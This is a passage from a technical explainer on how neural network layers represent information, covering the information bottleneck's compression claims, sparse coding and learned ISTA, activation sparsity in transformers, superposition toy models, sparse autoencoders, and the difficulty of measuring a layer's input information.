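The experiment also varied the width of the layers along with depth. The shallowest network had a single hidden layer of 12 neurons, while the last hidden layer of the deepest network had two. A narrower layer has fewer cells for the patterns to fall into. Two neurons with 30 intervals each make 900 cells, which can hold at most 9.8 of the 12 bits. Some of the stronger compression in deep networks may therefore come from narrow layers rather than depth. The faster training that the experiment showed could also have causes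 unrelated to diffusion.

### Single neurons and larger problems

The 50 networks had different weights but reached nearly the same points in the information plane, and the incoming weights of different neurons in a layer were almost uncorrelated. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby inferred that a huge number of different networks perform about equally well, and took this as a further reason to think that interpreting single weights or neurons "can be meaningless". That conclusion is disputable, because a neuron can have a clear role in one network even if other networks have no neuron with the same role.

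Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby said that the two phases seemed to be a general property of this kind of training but needed checking on larger problems. They repeated the analysis with a rule without rotational symmetry, based on a committee machine (a small network whose hidden units vote on the answer), and found similar paths with faster compression. On MNIST they examined only the gradients, not the information in the layers. The gradients changed from drift to diffusion, which they took to be enough for compression to occur. The 2019 work estimated the information in the layers of a tanh network on MNIST, again by binning, and reported that input information fell once the gradients became noisy. For a 32-layer image network with ReLU, it tracked only the gradients and the theoretical upper bound.

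Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017) was less cautious, presenting the idea as helping to explain why current AI algorithms succeed and perhaps also how human brains learn. Later checks narrowed the finding. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, reran the 12-digit task with activations coarse enough to compute the information exactly. They found compression in only one hidden layer, the last, and only with tanh. The 2026 *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* attribute the two phases to "the networks and estimator considered" in the 2017 study.

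The terms drift and diffusion have spread more widely than the measurements behind them. *Training Deep Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), on networks that solve physical equations, uses the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio to divide training into fitting, diffusion and diffusion equilibrium. In that work the ratio rises steadily during diffusion, whereas in the 2017 experiment a sharp fall in the ratio marked the start of diffusion.

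## The sparse coding account of what layers compute

Sparse coding began as an attempt to explain the brain's first visual area. Many neurons there, known as simple cells, respond to a short edge or bar at a particular place, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether a learning procedure would develop the same kind of response if it were trained only to describe photographs accurately and to keep few elements active in each description.

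### The objective and what it learned

The procedure describes an image patch x as a weighted sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on. The directions form the dictionary D, and the list of weights z is the code. In the form that is now most common, the objective to minimise is

E = ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the patch and its description. The second adds up the sizes of all the weights, and λ sets the price of activity. This price favours concentrated codes. The codes (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but the first costs λ and the second 1.41λ. (Olshausen and Field experimented with three penalties, including this one, and got similar results from all of them.)

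Learning alternates between two steps. The first finds the best code for each patch while keeping the dictionary fixed. The second adjusts the dictionary slightly to reduce the average remaining error over many patches.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 directions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery. After about 400,000 patches, nearly all the directions looked like short edges, each with its own position, angle and scale. Each direction covered a frequency range of 1.1 octaves on average, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and was somewhat less elongated. Principal components analysis, the standard way to find the main directions of variation in data, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly don't resemble the receptive fields of any known cortical cells. In tests on artificial images built from known sparse components, the training procedure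 recovered the components even when they overlapped.

This form of sparse coding uses no labels, and its aim differs from that of the information bottleneck. Olshausen and Field wanted to preserve the information in the image while lowering the entropy of each separate weight, which fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits during training. The method rearranges the input information and is meant to lose little of it; the reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

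### Why a larger dictionary helps

A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more directions than the input has dimensions. For example, three unit vectors 120 degrees apart form an overcomplete dictionary for the plane: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Describing d₂ or d₃ takes two non-zero weights on the usual perpendicular axes, but only one with this dictionary. If inputs mostly lie along these three directions, the larger dictionary gives the sparser description. *Learning Overcomplete Representations* lists greater robustness to noise and more flexibility in matching the structure of the data as other advantages of overcomplete dictionaries.

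The drawback is that a code is no longer unique. The three vectors add up to zero, so the codes (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) describe the same point. The penalty favors the first code because its weights add up to 1, while those of the second add up to 2.5.

Olshausen and Field (1997) point out in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* that when directions overlap, a sparse code uses only those needed to reconstruct the input. The weight on each direction therefore depends on more than how well that direction matches the input. This makes the code a nonlinear function of the input, even though the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the directions.

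### One step of the search is a network layer

With an overcomplete dictionary there is generally no formula for the best code, so one has to search for it. The iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts with all weights at zero and repeats two moves. It changes the weights to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks every weight by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If weights cannot be negative, one round is

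z ← ReLU(z + Dᵀ(x − Dz)/L − λ/L)

Here Dᵀx lists how well each direction matches the input (the dot products), and L controls the step size. L must be at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which is bigger when the directions overlap more. Starting from z = 0, the first round reduces to

z = ReLU(Dᵀx/L − λ/L)

This is a neural network layer with weights Dᵀ/L and bias −λ/L. Each neuron measures how well the input matches one dictionary direction and stays at zero unless the match exceeds λ.

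With the three vectors above, let x = d₁, λ = 0.2 and L = 1.5. The matches are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The first neuron's activation is (1 − 0.2)/1.5, or about 0.53. For the other two, (−0.5 − 0.2)/1.5 is negative, so ReLU sets their activations to 0, and the code is about (0.53, 0, 0). After one step, the right feature is active but its weight is too low. Two more steps raise the weight to 0.71 and then 0.77, and it converges to 0.8 rather than 1 because the penalty lowers it by λ.

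Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, make the same identification. They also show that excluding negative weights does not reduce expressive power, since a dictionary can include the opposite of each direction. Real layers have a different bias for each neuron, which corresponds to a different penalty for each feature. A positive bias fits less well because it would act as a reward for activity.

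### What one layer misses, and learned ISTA

A single step gives a poor code when two directions are similar. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are only 20 degrees apart, and again x = d₁ and λ = 0.2. The matches are 1 and 0.94, so one step gives about (0.41, 0.38), as if both features were present. The best code is (0.8, 0). To find it, the weights must influence one another so that the first feature can "explain away" the second. ISTA does this through the term Dz, but here it needs about 50 rounds to bring the second weight to zero.

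Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, got much of this benefit in far fewer rounds. They wrote ISTA as

z ← h(Wx + Sz)

where h is the shrinking function, W = Dᵀ/L, and S = I − DᵀD/L contains the mutual inhibition between overlapping directions. They then fixed the number of rounds, treated each round as a layer, and trained W, S and the thresholds instead of calculating them from the dictionary. The training targets were optimal codes that a slower algorithm had computed beforehand. This is learned ISTA, or LISTA.

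The tests used image patches of 10 by 10 pixels and dictionaries of 100 and 400 directions. The errors below are squared differences from the optimal code. FISTA is a faster variant of ISTA.

| Method | Error, 100 directions | Error, 400 directions |
|---|---|---|
| One trained layer with tanh | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| One trained layer with shrinkage | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| LISTA, 1 round | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| LISTA, 7 rounds | 0.52 | 1.62 |
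| FISTA, 1 round | 21 | 22 |

FISTA needed 18 rounds to match one round of LISTA with the smaller dictionary, and 35 rounds with the larger one. The tanh layer performed poorly, partly because tanh is steep around zero, which makes it hard to produce values close to zero. Gregor and LeCun also trained a version of another search algorithm, coordinate descent, and used its codes to classify handwritten digits. After ten steps, the trained version had an error rate of 2.32%, compared with 5.24% for ten steps of the untrained algorithm and 2.15% for exact codes.

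LISTA can beat the general algorithm because it only has to work on inputs like those it was trained on. The result shows that a few ordinary layers can compute good sparse codes. But LISTA was trained with the correct codes as targets, so the result does not show that ordinary training leads to such codes.

Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024), in *Poisson Variational Autoencoder*, did not use those targets. Their network learns the dictionary and a feedforward encoder together, and its neurons emit whole numbers of spikes. A penalty on firing rates follows from their objective, so they did not have to add one. On natural image patches, the network learned edge-like features, while the standard version with Gaussian activations learned principal components. In a follow-up, *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders*, Vafaii and Yates (2026) raised the weight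 on this penalty, and the spiking network became steadily sparser. A Gaussian network with ReLU did not, so ReLU alone does not explain the effect. But both networks learn to reconstruct their input, unlike an ordinary classifier.

### From one layer to many

Papyan and colleagues extended the account to deep networks by assuming that the code is itself built from a sparse code:

X = D₁Γ₁, Γ₁ = D₂Γ₂, …, with every Γ sparse

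In an image, Γ₁ might represent edges and Γ₂ combinations of edges, called atoms and molecules respectively. One can estimate Γ₁ by applying a single thresholding step to X, then estimate Γ₂ by applying another to the estimate of Γ₁, and so on. With ReLU as the thresholding function, this procedure is exactly the forward pass of a convolutional network, the standard design for images, in which small filters slide across the picture.

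Their theorems say when this works. The main quantity is the coherence μ, the largest overlap (absolute dot product) between any two directions in a dictionary. The codes are unique if the number of active weights at every layer is below

½(1 + 1/μ)

With μ = 0.1, up to five weights can be active. For the three vectors 120 degrees apart, μ is 0.5 and only one weight can be active. In convolutional layers, this limit applies to the weights that affect any one patch, so a large image can have many active weights in total.

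Uniqueness does not mean that a forward pass finds the codes. For that, the theorem has a stricter condition, which without noise is

number active < ½(1 + (1/μ) × |smallest active weight| / |largest weight|)

With μ = 0.1, the guarantee covers up to two active features if the weakest is half as strong as the strongest, but none if the weakest is only a tenth as strong, because overlap from a strong feature can look like a weak one. When the condition holds and the thresholds are set correctly, the forward pass identifies exactly the right active features, and the error in their strengths is bounded. Noise makes the condition stricter. The proof uses a two-sided version of ReLU that lets negative weights through.

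Running the full search at each layer removes the dependence on relative strength. Without noise, it recovers the codes exactly whenever the uniqueness condition holds. When the search is unrolled into layers, they share weights and have shortcut connections, and Papyan and colleagues loosely compare this structure to residual networks. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) also interprets transformers as unrolled optimisation.

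The guarantees weaken quickly with depth. For the full search with noise, each layer multiplies the limit on the error by 7.5 times the square root of the number of active weights in a patch. With four active weights per patch, the limit after three layers is 3,375 times the original noise. These are worst-case limits, and real errors may be far smaller.

A more basic worry is that realistic data may not fit the model. If one picks dictionaries at random and builds a signal from a sparse deepest code, the codes nearer the input are no longer sparse. Papyan and colleagues tested their methods on synthetic signals made from one filter per layer, with a first-layer coherence of only 0.000244. *Multi-Layer Convolutional Sparse Modeling* (2017) later showed that the filters must be trained for the model to contain any non-trivial signals, and gave a method for learning them from real data.

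### How sparse trained layers are

The sparse coding account predicts that few neurons in a layer are active at once. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) tested this in transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer alternates attention, which moves information between positions in a text, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. In the models it studied, each MLP maps 768 numbers to a hidden layer of 3,072 neurons, applies ReLU, and maps the result back to 768 numbers. The hidden layer is four times as wide as its input, much like an overcomplete dictionary.

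Before training, about half the neurons were active on any input, as expected with random weights. After training, an average of 3.0% were active in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3% in ViT-B/16, an image classifier. Wider models had more active neurons, but these made up a smaller share of the total. In the first layer of T5, every neuron was active at least occasionally, and about 93.5% were active less than a tenth of the time, so the sparsity did not come from neurons that never fire.

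This is sparse, but not sparse enough for the theorems above to apply. Any set of 3,072 directions in 768 dimensions must include a pair that overlaps by at least 0.031 (the Welch bound), so the uniqueness guarantee covers at most 16 active neurons, and T5-Base's sparsest layer has about 34. Its codes may still be recoverable, but these theorems don't guarantee it.

Later measurements depend heavily on the activation function. *BitSparse* (2026) examined two language models that use squared ReLU, which has the same zeros as ReLU. *Stochastic activations* (2025) compared ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function that is almost never exactly zero. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) measured both squared ReLU and SwiGLU, which multiplies one weighted sum by the SiLU of another.

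| Model | Activation function | Activations that are exactly zero | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | ReLU | 97.0% | Li and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | ReLU | 93.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Language model, 1.5 billion parameters | ReLU | 94.8% | *Stochastic activations* |
| Nemotron-H, 8 billion parameters | Squared ReLU | 92.7% | *BitSparse* |
| Small GPT, 162 million parameters | Squared ReLU | 82% | *BitSparse* |
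| Partially gated model | Squared ReLU | 85.7% | *Partial Gating* |
| Partially gated model | SwiGLU | Almost none | *Partial Gating* |

The 94.8% figure overstates the case, because many neurons in that model had weights close to zero and were simply dead.

The last row matters most for current systems. According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU is the most widely used design of its kind, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral models. Such layers can be sparse only in the looser sense that many activations are too small to matter. In a SwiGLU model, *Partial Gating* found that removing the smallest half of the activations barely raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 13.97 to 14.02. Removing 80% raised it to 14.96. So many activations can be removed with little harm, but fewer than the zeros in ReLU models would suggest. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language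 Models* (2025) similarly looks for the highest sparsity that does not noticeably harm quality, and reports that pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning models all tolerate some sparsity.

Smooth activation functions do not seem essential to performance. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with each type and found equal prediction loss, though task accuracy was slightly better with SiLU.

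### Prediction without reconstruction

The main objection to this account is that most networks are trained to predict labels or the next word, which does not require their layers to describe the input. For example, a network can classify cats without representing the wallpaper behind them, but omitting the wallpaper from a sparse code would increase its reconstruction error.

Earlier sparse coding methods had used labels to choose the dictionary while still requiring each code to reconstruct its input. Papyan and colleagues show that the multilayer version of this problem becomes identical to training a convolutional network once a forward pass replaces the exact search for the codes. On this view, the labels determine which features are worth including in the dictionary.

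But that replacement also removes the requirement to reconstruct the input. Any ReLU layer with negative biases is formally one step of ISTA for some dictionary, even if its weights are random and its activations describe the input badly. The identity is informative only if the trained directions overlap little and the inputs are sums of a few of them. The recoverability tests by Spiridonov and colleagues suggest that these conditions are more plausible for early layers, whose inputs a linear decoder could reconstruct almost completely, than for late ones.

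Another reply is that prediction produces sparsity by itself. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for the start of training. Suppose a layer's activations p feed into random output weights, where vᵢ is the list of weights leaving neuron i. With squared error, the expected slope of the loss with respect to an active neuron is

E[∂loss/∂pᵢ] = pᵢ E‖vᵢ‖² > 0

The other terms average to zero because the output weights are not yet related to the labels or to each other. An active neuron therefore adds noise to the output, and gradient descent reduces its activation. The proof also covers the usual classification loss. It no longer applies once training has made the output weights depend on the data, but in practice activity keeps falling for some time after that.

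Sparse activity also does little or no harm to prediction. When Li and colleagues kept only the 128 largest activations in each MLP of an image classifier, accuracy was 74.83%, compared with 74.85% without the limit. With 40% of the training labels replaced at random, the network with the limit was more accurate, at 62.13% compared with 59.44%.

These results explain why networks without a reconstruction goal are sparse, but they also make sparsity weaker evidence for the sparse coding account. Li and colleagues trained the image classifier on random labels, and separately on images of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. Random pixels contain no edges or objects, so sparse activity alone cannot show that the active neurons represent features of the input.

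In a more modest version of the account, features may be directions in activation space that each involve many neurons, rather than one direction per neuron. The layer's activations replace x in the objective and are modeled as a sum of a few active directions. A researcher can try to recover the code after training by fitting a sparse autoencoder to the activations. The network never has to reconstruct anything, so the objection about reconstruction no longer applies, but this version needs its own evidence that activations are such sums.

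## Superposition: more features than neurons

A layer of N neurons can fit only N feature directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit many more if they overlap slightly. According to the superposition hypothesis, trained networks use these extra directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition as an explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

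Such neurons can also occur without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features at right angles whose directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the features don't overlap. Testing the hypothesis requires examining the feature directions, which nobody knows in advance in a real network. Elhage and colleagues therefore built a small network whose features they chose.

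### The toy model

The input is a list f of feature strengths. The network squeezes it into a layer x that has fewer neurons than there are features, then tries to rebuild the list:

x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and x is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of x with that feature's direction, adds a bias, and sets negative results to 0. This computation has the same form as the first step of ISTA, with W as the dictionary.

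Each feature is zero with probability S (its sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − fᵢ′)², where the importance Iᵢ weights the squared error in feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the N most important features and ignores the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the number it keeps depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two neurons for five features of differing importance. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

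The ReLU makes this possible by removing some of the interference. If two features' directions point partly away from each other and only one feature is active, the other gets a negative reading, which the ReLU correctly sets to 0. A negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps, but it also lowers the readings of active features.

### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring directions then have a dot product of 0.309, and non-neighbours −0.809. A bias of −0.309 exactly cancels the overlap between neighbours. If the features are numbered around the circle and every active feature has strength 1, the readings are:

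| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it and no others, but its value is too low. Trained networks make the directions slightly longer to compensate. When two neighbours are active, the network recovers both exactly, because their overlap cancels the bias. When two non-neighbours are active, it loses both, because each gets a value of 1 − 0.809 − 0.309, which is below zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, overlaps with both and appears at 0.31 although it is absent.

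This matters less when features are rarely active. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 2.3% of inputs. The pentagon's expected squared error over all five features is then about 0.044, compared with 0.14 for a layer that stores two features perfectly and always outputs the average for the other three. If each feature is active half the time, the pentagon's error is 1.47 and the other layer's is 0.75. The two errors are equal when each feature is active about 27% of the time.

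### Phase changes and shapes

The smallest case has two features and one neuron. The neuron can store one feature and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions, so that its value is f₁ − f₂. Storing both fails only when both features are active and cancel. For features that are either 0 or 1, and active with probability p, Shi and colleagues calculate an error of 2p² for storing both, and p for dropping one and reading it as 0. Storing both is better when p is below 1/2, or below 1/3 if the network outputs the dropped feature's average instead of 0.

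Elhage and colleagues took two features and one neuron, and varied the sparsity of both features and the importance of one of them. The best layout switched abruptly between dropping that feature, storing both features in the neuron, and using the neuron for that feature alone. They call this a phase change, and their calculations for idealised layouts also show a jump. In the information bottleneck's phase transitions, by contrast, the information rises smoothly from zero after a split.

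With 400 equally important features and 30 neurons, the features formed separate groups with regular shapes. Features in different groups were at right angles and did not interfere. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The shares clustered at 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. A pentagon, for instance, fits five features into two dimensions.

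The shapes distort when the features are less uniform. When one feature in a pentagon became rarer, the others moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. Features that tend to occur together ended up at right angles if there was room, and side by side if not. Features that never occur together ended up opposite each other, where their interference does no harm.

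Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was "too elegant to be true" and peculiar to their model. Shi and colleagues support that suspicion, citing a toy model with a different loss that forms one large block, and others with correlated data that form clusters and cycles. The particular shapes are therefore a poor guide to what a language model contains, but the trade-off between dropping a feature and tolerating interference probably applies more widely.

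### How many features fit

Suppose a layer has N neurons and M possible features, of which at most k are active at once. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list from a small number of measurements, shows that about k log(M/k) neurons are enough to recover every such list exactly. Because M is inside the logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons for a fixed k.

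But this result requires a search for the sparsest code, and a neuron in the next layer can only take a weighted sum. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that about k² log M neurons are enough for a fixed weighted sum to read each feature to within an error ε, and that at least about (k²/log k) log(M/k) are necessary. The number of features can still be exponential in the number of neurons, but doubling the number of active features requires almost four times as many neurons.

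The sufficient number comes from random directions. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features produce at most ε of interference, and overlaps that small require N to grow with (k/ε)². The lower bound also covers layers that read a feature along a different direction from the one that represents it. In these layers, interference comes only from the overlap between one feature's reading direction and another's representing direction, so two features can be represented by similar directions and still be read without error. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to the reading step helps little.

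These bounds cover every combination of active features, including the rare ones whose interference all adds up in the same direction. For most combinations, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that for random directions and no other noise, the readings are accurate with probability at least 1 − δ if

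N ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2M/δ)

For 100,000 features with ten active, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 1,350 neurons. A similar calculation for random directions that must work for every combination of active features gives about 22,000. With twenty active features, the two figures rise to about 2,700 and 88,000. The smaller figures assume that which features are active is unrelated to how their directions overlap, and training could make this assumption more or less accurate.

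Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner instead ask how much superposition can reduce the toy model's loss. They use no bias and replace the ReLU with an odd power such as t³. Without overlapping directions, the network can reduce the loss by an amount of order pN, where p is the probability that a feature is active. For the cube, overlapping directions raise this to order pN³ when p is below about 1/N³ and there are more than N³ features. Ten neurons can then reduce the loss about as much as a thousand neurons without overlap, apart from constant factors. For less sparse features, their upper and lower bounds no longer match, so the best possible reduction is unknown. The proof does not cover ReLU.

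### Storing features and computing with them

A useful layer also has to compute new features from the ones it receives. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a network to compute absolute values. Since |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f), the obvious method uses two neurons per feature. When the features were sparse, the network instead shared neurons between features. Where sharing would have raised the wrong output, another neuron lowered that output, and the final ReLU set any negative result to zero.

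Computing with features nevertheless requires more neurons than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit about networks that must be able to output any list of M′ signals, in any order, where each signal indicates whether two particular features are both active. Specifying the order alone takes about M′ log M′ bits. A network with a few layers of N neurons has on the order of N² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, M′ can be at most about N²/log N. A single layer of N neurons could store exponentially many features. The limit applies to a design that must handle every such list, and a particular list may need fewer neurons.

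Training may not find such solutions even where they exist. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 features. A follow-up study found that the network's advantage came from a linear mixing of the features, accidentally included in the set-up, and disappeared without it. On the corrected task, training with squared error produced a network that computed half the features and ignored the rest. Penalising large errors more heavily produced a network that did share neurons between features, with 5 to 7 neurons used for each feature and each neuron used for 10 to 12 features.

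Interference also makes the weights harder to interpret, because a weight between two features may reflect a real connection or only an overlap with other features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard this as a central obstacle to explaining a whole model rather than its behaviour on one example. Shi and colleagues report that real weights and interference weights were similar in size for one feature in a small language model, so ignoring small weights would not separate them.

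### Sparse autoencoders

To estimate the unknown feature directions of a real network, researchers fit a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the activations x of one layer:

z = ReLU(Ux + a)

x̂ = Dz + c

Training adjusts U, D and the biases a and c to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, while the original network stays fixed. The entries of z are the SAE's latents, and the columns of D form its dictionary. There are usually many more latents than neurons. A latent does not necessarily correspond to a feature that the network uses.

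An SAE computes its code in one step, so similar directions cannot suppress one another as they do in a full search. Vompa points out that standard SAEs therefore face the same limit as weighted sums. A network with many layers could, in principle, pack features more densely and separate them over several steps, and an SAE would miss those features.

The penalty λ also makes the latents too weak, as in the earlier example where the best code was 0.8 instead of 1. Some designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest latents (TopK) instead of penalizing their size. Another problem is that some latents are "dead", meaning they never become active. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of latents can be dead without preventive measures, and that an improved training method kept this to 7% of 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

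SAEs produce recognisable features at scale. One for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were ever active. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, and found chains of increasingly specific features, such as food, potatoes and hash browns, or music, jazz and John Coltrane. But researchers choose the number of latents. The developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, warn that an SAE with 30 million latents would not show that a model has 30 million features. The same caution applies to methods that count features from latents, such as the entropy-based count of Bereska and colleagues.

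Some evidence suggests that latents describe a network's computation more compactly than neurons do. Shi and colleagues cite a study of how a 70-million-parameter language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 latents explained most of the model's behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. But the explanation also had to include what the SAEs failed to reconstruct, and removing that severely disrupted the model.

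### Tests of what the latents represent

Board games allow a stricter test, because researchers know the state of the board. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs trained on a model that had learned chess from lists of moves. "Coverage" measures how well single latents identify facts about the board, and "reconstruction" how well selected latents recover the whole position:

| Method | Coverage | Reconstruction |
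|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear classifiers trained on labelled positions | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The gap between the trained and random models shows that the SAE recovered some of what the chess model had learned. The classifiers show that the activations contain much more that the SAE did not isolate. Because the classifiers were trained with labels, the comparison tests how much an SAE recovers, not whether it does so more efficiently.

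The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers test SAEs indirectly. One test, sparse probing, measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from only one or a few latents. In a large 2025 comparison, SAEs beat individual neurons and principal components on this test. But in 2026 Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with either the dictionary or the encoder frozen at random values, or with the dictionary allowed to change only slightly. These restricted SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing with one latent, against 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated test of how well descriptions written by people or a model predict the latents.

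So a high score on these tests is weak evidence that training has found the network's own directions. However, the controls kept some trained parts, and the gap in sparse probing grew when classifiers could use five latents. On a task where researchers knew which edits should change a model's answer, a frozen random dictionary did much worse than trained ones. But on another editing test, Korznikov and colleagues' restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and ordinary ones scored 0.72. So even tests that intervene on the network can fail to distinguish learned directions from largely random ones.

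An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, two SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions from the same kind of data. An SAE may therefore miss a feature because of its design, even when the network represents that feature.

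Some features may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues discuss language models that represent the days of the week around a circle in a plane, and changing the activations in that plane changes the models' answers. The circle might be one two-dimensional feature or several correlated one-dimensional features compressed into the plane. Researchers cannot tell which from an SAE that represents features only as single directions.

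### Random seeds and feature splitting

Peng and colleagues cite earlier findings that SAEs differing only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights, learn different features. Because the network is the same, these differences come from the method. Features can also change with dictionary size, as when a single latent in a small SAE splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. This splitting raises the question of whether a correct set of features exists.

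Sparsity is part of the problem because it favors combining features. The word "apple" could activate one latent for words that begin with "a" and another for the fruit. If a single "apple" latent also encodes the first letter, one fewer latent is active, but the latent for words that begin with "a" no longer activates on "apple". This is called absorption. In the 2025 comparison, larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but had more absorption in almost every design. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to reconstruct the activations with small parts of its dictionary as well as the whole. In a separate test, it reduced absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity.

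Peng and colleagues argue that a correct set of features could still exist. They prove that if activations are sums of a few features in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes them exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many active features. For example, a combined word for "tree by a sidewalk" is convenient for describing that scene, but not for describing a tree on its own. They also prove that, under certain conditions, dictionaries that are too small still recover the most common features, and larger ones recover more of them. If this is right, common features should persist as SAEs grow. The theorem does not guarantee this for rare features, which may account for much of the variation between SAEs.

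They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, where a match meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees). This threshold is loose for two copies of the same feature but far above chance, since random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15% and usually close to none.

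This is good evidence that SAEs find some stable structure in these two models, but it does not show that the models use that structure. About 30% of the directions have no consistent match, and the comparison does not directly test different random seeds.

The experiments also suggest that an overly strict sparsity limit caused some of the splitting. As the SAEs grew, the latent for words beginning with "a" first got worse at detecting them, while narrower latents took over, and then improved again in the largest SAEs. The smaller SAEs could use only 32 or 64 latents at a time, while the two largest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller ones 128 as well, the dip disappeared.

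## Whether the information a layer keeps about its input can be measured

The fall in input information that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported depended on sorting each activation into one of 30 intervals. Without this sorting, the input information in a tanh network like theirs stays at 12 bits throughout training for almost any choice of weights.

### Infinite or constant

Suppose X is a random number between 0 and 1, and a neuron outputs X unchanged. Rounding the activation to one binary digit leaves 1 bit of information about X, and rounding it to ten digits leaves 10 bits. Each further digit adds another bit and there is no last digit, so the unrounded activation carries infinitely many bits. If the neuron applies tanh to X, the information is still infinite, because tanh is always increasing, even where it looks flat, and so each activation still corresponds to exactly one input.

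Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that, in networks without randomness, I(X;T) is infinite for almost all weights if the inputs vary continuously and the network uses one of many common activation functions. These include tanh and leaky ReLU, which gives negative numbers a small slope instead of setting them to 0. I(X;T) can be finite for an ordinary ReLU layer, but only in special cases, such as when every neuron outputs 0 for every input.

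Measuring the information over a finite dataset makes it finite but no more useful. If the examples are equally likely and no two have the same activations, the information is the logarithm of the number of examples, which is 12 bits for the 4,096 patterns and 13.3 bits for the 10,000 test images of MNIST. If some examples share activations, it is the entropy of the distinct activations. Geiger points out that most networks give every example different activations, so the value never changes.

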